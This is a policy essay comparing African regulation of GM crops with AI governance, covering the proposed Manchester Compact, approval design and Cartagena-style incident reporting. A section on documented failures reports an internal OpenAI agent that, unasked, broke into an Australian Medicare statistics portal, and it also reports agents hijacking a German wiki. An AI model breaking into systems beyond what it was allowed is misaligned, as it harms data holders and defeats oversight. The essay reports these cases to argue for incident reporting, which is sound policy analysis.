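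A regional bloc could give African governments more bargaining power than an advisory council. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that ministers of the Community, which includes Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Rwanda, had a draft AI strategy before them in November 2026. A company might ignore one country's request for safety tests but could lose more business by ignoring the same request from several. COMESA's experience with GM crops is discouraging, though, because its members agreed on a common policy but still decided separately.

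### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026, warning that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

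The announcement names no African country, and the states whose agreement matters most are those where companies build frontier models. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. African governments have much less leverage than they had in the Cartagena Protocol negotiations, where they could bargain as importers entitled to refuse seed at the border.

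They could still gain from the compact, because an African regulator with no power over an American developer could read any incident report the developer had to publish. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The Carolina Principles need not conflict with the compact, because they allow new rules for problems that existing law cannot handle, and loss of control over an AI system is a plausible example.

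South Africa expects to return to the G20 under Britain's presidency, so Africa should have two seats when the negotiations begin, South Africa's and the African Union's. The Institute for Security Studies warns that if Africa stays silent for a year, that could become the baseline for what the continent can expect from the G20. Kenya, the only African founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, has no G20 seat and would have to rely on the African Union to speak for it.

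## How far does the comparison between GM crops and AI hold?

Published comparisons between GM crops and AI mostly concern Europe, the United States and Australia. The abstract of *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, an essay on the website AI Pulse, describes genetic modification as a long-awaited and mostly American technology that promises longer lives and less poverty. According to the abstract, most scientists consider the products safe, but some commentators warn that careless or malicious use could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. Much of this description would fit AI equally well. However, the resemblance lies mainly in people's hopes and fears, and a regulator also needs to know whether government restrictions would affect the two technologies in similar ways.

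In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) proposes GM crops as one of the closer matches to AI, because campaigners against them also faced powerful companies. Harrison argues that a good comparison should match AI in who is developing the technology and why people want to stop it. Electricity is a weaker match because individual tinkerers developed it, whereas a handful of huge companies build frontier AI models amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison also argues that a technology can be delayed even if it eventually spreads, in response to the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's claim that general-purpose technologies such as printing always spread in the end. Harrison estimates that protests raised the probability of Europe's halt on GM approvals by 30 to 50 percentage points.

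That figure is a personal judgement, and Harrison has taken part in AI protests. Even if it is right, African campaigners can learn little from it, because Europe was a large market that seed and food companies wanted to keep. The lesson also depends on which technology AI is compared with. *Exploring the Precautionary Principle in AI Development*, a forum post, discusses GM crops alongside nuclear power, and someone who starts from Chernobyl will probably want stricter AI rules than someone who starts from Bt cotton. It is safer to compare the features that matter to a regulator one at a time.

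### Who builds the technology, and who bears the harm?

A few foreign companies develop most GM seed and most frontier models and hold most of the safety data, which is a good reason in both cases to make the developer produce the evidence. But African governments have much less control over AI development. Breeders developing a cowpea or banana for African farmers have to test it in Africa, so a government can stop the work by refusing field trials, as Tanzania's did. A company can build a frontier model without a permit from any African government, and it would still finish the model if Kenya banned every use of it.

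The harm also falls on different people. A farmer who chooses a poor GM seed bears much of the loss, although a neighbour may suffer from stray pollen. When a bank buys a faulty credit-scoring system, borrowers who are wrongly refused bear much of the loss, and they may never learn that software made the decision. A farmer can stop buying bad seed and a student can stop using a bad chatbot tutor, but borrowers cannot choose which system their bank uses. A precautionary rule should therefore be stricter for organisations that use AI to make decisions about other people than for people who use it for themselves.

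### Can a border stop it, and can anyone take it back?

Farmers have to bring GM seed to a field and grow it there. People can use a hosted AI model over the internet while it runs on the company's computers, or download an open-weight model and run it on their own.

| | GM seed | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it enters a country | By road, sea or air | Over the internet, at every use | Over the internet, once |
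| How fast it spreads | Season by season | As fast as people open accounts | As fast as people copy the files |
| Who can withdraw it | A buyer that controls the whole crop, if there is one | The company or its home government | Nobody, once copies are in circulation |

Farmers and dealers have often evaded restrictions on GM seed, but they needed time to multiply it. A model can reach thousands of users in an afternoon, so people would evade a national ban much sooner. A government can order network operators to block a chatbot, but users can disguise their location, and anyone who has already downloaded a model can run it offline.

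A ban on a particular use of AI is easier to enforce than a ban on a model. Banks, hospitals and ministries have premises, licences and records that an inspector can check, whether they downloaded their software or use it through a company's server. Neither ban would catch a fraudster working from home.

Kenya's Court of Appeal blocked GM maize partly because nobody could withdraw the seed once farmers had spread it. This argument applies strongly to releasing an open-weight model but only weakly to a hosted one, which the company can correct or switch off for every user at once. In that respect, a hosted model is safer to try than a GM crop. But switching it off does not recover a leaked medical record or compensate a borrower who lost a house. The company also decides whether to switch it off, so an African ministry that wants to be able to stop using a model needs a contract it can leave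 and staff who can still do the work without the model.

Publishing a downloadable AI model is irreversible, and it usually happens in the United States or China. An African rule requiring approval before release would therefore not prevent publication unless the developer's own government enforced a similar rule. However, someone has to run a downloaded model, whereas maize can reproduce in a field on its own. A regulator can therefore act against a local business that runs the model illegally, even though other copies remain.

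### What exactly would a regulator approve?

A GM permit covers one genetic change in one crop, and assessors can compare the modified plant with its conventional counterpart. An AI model has no such counterpart, and the same model may draft letters, suggest drug doses and write software. Assessors can infer little about how well it does one of these tasks from a good result in another.

A regulator can compare a particular use of AI with existing practice, for example by checking whether a credit-scoring system refuses more good borrowers than the bank's loan officers did, or whether nurses make fewer mistakes with an AI assistant than without one. Permission to use a system for lending therefore resembles a GM permit more closely than general permission to sell a model does.

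Defining AI too broadly can also burden harmless products. Botes (2023), in *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, complains that the European Union's 2021 draft AI law listed so many techniques that even a pocket calculator might count as AI. For AI combined with human genetics, Botes prefers the precautionary principle to fixed risk tiers, partly because officials can apply it promptly while a statute takes years to pass. Kenya's ban on GM food shows the danger of letting officials act this quickly, because nothing forced the cabinet to reconsider.

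Regulators of gene editing have faced a similar problem of definition. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* describes how some people saw gene editing in farming as a continuation of traditional breeding, while others saw a modern biotechnology that raised new questions about whose interests it served. Kenya and South Africa now classify some gene-edited plants differently. Governments could disagree in the same way about whether AI is ordinary software, which existing laws can handle, or something that needs its own law. They can avoid much of this argument by regulating decisions such as loan refusals, whatever technique is used to make them, because a simple formula can refuse loans as unfairly as a frontier model can.

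### Australia's gene technology regulator as a model

Powles and Yusoff, in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, disagree and want a dedicated AI regulator. Their model is Australia's Office of the Gene Technology Regulator, established in 2001. They attribute its success to a single mission of protecting people and the environment, expert advice that insulates decisions from lobbying, and public consultation. One committee advises the regulator on technical matters and another on ethics and community concerns. More than 200 accredited institutions manage day-to-day risks through their own biosafety committees.

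Powles and Yusoff also answer the objection that AI is already too widespread and has too many uses to regulate. They point out that the methods of molecular biology are widespread too, yet the Australian regulator oversees all uses of gene technology and exempts or lightly regulates the low-risk ones. This is a good answer for companies that develop AI and large organisations that use it. A big hospital, for example, could have an AI committee much like a university's biosafety committee. Their answer is less convincing for the millions of people and small firms who use AI outside accredited institutions.

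A regulator with a single mission would be valuable in Africa, where public bodies sometimes promote a technology while helping to regulate it. Powles and Yusoff conclude that regulating a promising technology until it has a record of safe use "saves" innovation, but Ethiopia's experience shows that this depends on the rules. Ethiopia's first biosafety law lacked Australia's exemptions for low-risk work, and research stopped. An African AI regulator on the Australian model would need similar exemptions from the start, because it would have far fewer experts than Australia's to examine applications.

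### How long would an approval stay useful?

South African farmers grew the first type of Bt maize for more than ten years before seed companies replaced it. AI companies often replace a frontier model within months, and they can change a hosted model without renaming it. If a regulator took the 270 days that the Cartagena Protocol allows for a decision on seed, it might approve a model that its developer had already retired.

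One solution is to approve a use and require every new version to pass the same tests. A health ministry could keep a set of questions in Kiswahili about common illnesses and run them again after each update. It would have to keep the questions secret and replace some of them regularly, because a company could otherwise train its model to answer them. Retesting would cost much less than a new assessment, but the questions might miss a danger that appears only in the new version.

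The speed of change in AI also makes waiting less useful, because some of the models a regulator learns about during a year's delay will no longer be on sale by the end of it. But AI regulators can learn more from other countries than biosafety regulators can, because the same software flaw may appear in both Nairobi and Sydney, whereas gene flow depends on local plants.

### GM crops have a good safety record, and AI has documented failures

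The strongest objection to the comparison is that the evidence of harm differs. People have eaten approved GM crops for three decades without a confirmed illness from the genetic modification, while governments have already documented failures of AI systems. Even if African governments were too cautious about GM crops, that would not show that caution about AI is also a mistake.

An incident in Australia shows the difference. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain unpublished data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and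 lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past test and training runs. The company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

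The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). More worryingly, nobody had asked the agent to attack anything, and the company took almost two months to find out that it had.

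The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described another case, in which OpenAI models accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their hacking ability. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters published the story. These incidents do not show how often agents misbehave, because outsiders learn only of cases that companies or journalists reveal.

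The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses GM crops to argue that AI needs little regulation. The precautionary principle is about harm that nobody has yet shown, but AI agents have already carried out break-ins, so a government can legislate against these without invoking it. Such a law would be consistent even with the advice of Nvidia's Jensen Huang to regulate only "practical and actual harm". Precaution is still needed for harms on a scale nobody has seen, such as an agent disabling a hospital's computers. Harrison wrote in 2023 that AI had not yet had a warning comparable to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Medicare breach is far milder, but it makes the larger harm more plausible.

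### Could advance informed agreement work for AI?

Advance informed agreement, the Cartagena Protocol's rule for first shipments, would not have prevented the Medicare breach. OpenAI was using the agent internally and had not shipped it to Australia or offered it to anyone there. Unlike a GM plant in an American greenhouse, which cannot damage a field in Zambia, an AI agent in an American data centre can damage any computer it can reach, so it can harm a country that had no chance to refuse it.

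Article 17 of the Protocol fits better. It covers accidents in which a modified organism may cross a border unintentionally and do significant harm. A government must notify the affected countries as soon as it knows of such a release and consult them about a response. Each member also names a contact point to receive these notices. If a similar rule had bound OpenAI, the company would have had to report the breach by 12 August, 29 days before it did, to an office already named to receive such reports.

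The rule would need two changes for AI. First, the duty to report would have to fall on companies, because Article 17 binds governments, and the United States, which has never joined the Protocol, would probably not accept a similar treaty on AI soon. Second, companies would have to look for incidents, since otherwise a company could avoid reporting a break-in by not checking its records.

Australia is planning something close to this. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including cases of a model acting against its developers' intentions. A new regulator could fine companies that failed to comply. It was unclear whether OpenAI's breach had broken any existing law. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements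 for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also wants AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly because this would give the government more leverage over them.

Few African governments have that leverage unless they act as a bloc. A contact point is much cheaper and needs no treaty. Even Services Australia, which has a round-the-clock security centre, took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email. A health ministry without such a team might never notice such an email.

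Prior consent could still work for a narrower purpose, such as the sale of an AI system to African hospitals, schools or police forces. Before the first sale, the company would send the national authority a notice identifying the model and its intended use, with test results in local languages, known incidents and any restrictions in the company's home country. The authority could share the review with its neighbours, as COMESA's members hoped to do for GM crops, and each government would then decide for itself.

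The rule on silence would be the hardest part to adapt. Under the Protocol, a government that fails to answer has not consented. If an AI authority with five employees applied that rule to every product, it would block useful tools because it had no time to review them, and many people would use them anyway. But if silence always counted as consent, a company could get approval by waiting for the deadline to pass. A workable compromise would let low-risk uses go ahead after, say, 60 days without an answer, but require an explicit decision before a public body used AI to diagnose patients or identify suspects.

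### Does AI make delay more expensive?

Supporters of rapid adoption object to the comparison because they think African governments would lose far more by delaying AI than they did by delaying GM crops. GM maize helps people who grow or eat maize, but AI might help in almost every part of an economy. A country with few doctors also has more to gain from a good AI medical assistant than a country with many.

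One feature on Harrison's list for comparison is whether citizens personally lose something when a technology is restricted. European shoppers barely noticed the absence of GM food, but someone who uses a chatbot every day would immediately notice a ban. The real-options rule also favours adopting hosted tools early, because their possible benefits are large and a disappointed clinic can often stop using them easily. This is a strong argument against a general ban on AI or a requirement that every product wait for a licence.

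The comparison with GM crops is a weaker argument against delaying a particular use of AI than against a broad ban. Kenya's ban covered every GM food, but a government that postponed automated credit scoring would not stop a nurse from using a translation tool. Catching up is also easier with AI. After a government lifts a ban on a GM crop, farmers may wait years for field trials and enough seed. A hosted model is available the day a restriction ends, and by then it may be better or cheaper. The main exception is local developers, who could lose customers and experienced staff during a long delay and might not get them back.

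The benefits also need testing. Forecasts of what AI will do for Africa often come from companies that sell it, and some forecasts for GM crops were far too high. But a government can test an AI tool sooner than a crop. A health ministry could choose 50 clinics at random, give half of them a diagnostic assistant for six months, and compare how many patients in each group received the right treatment. A similar test of Bt maize takes at least one growing season, and may need another if stem borers don't appear.
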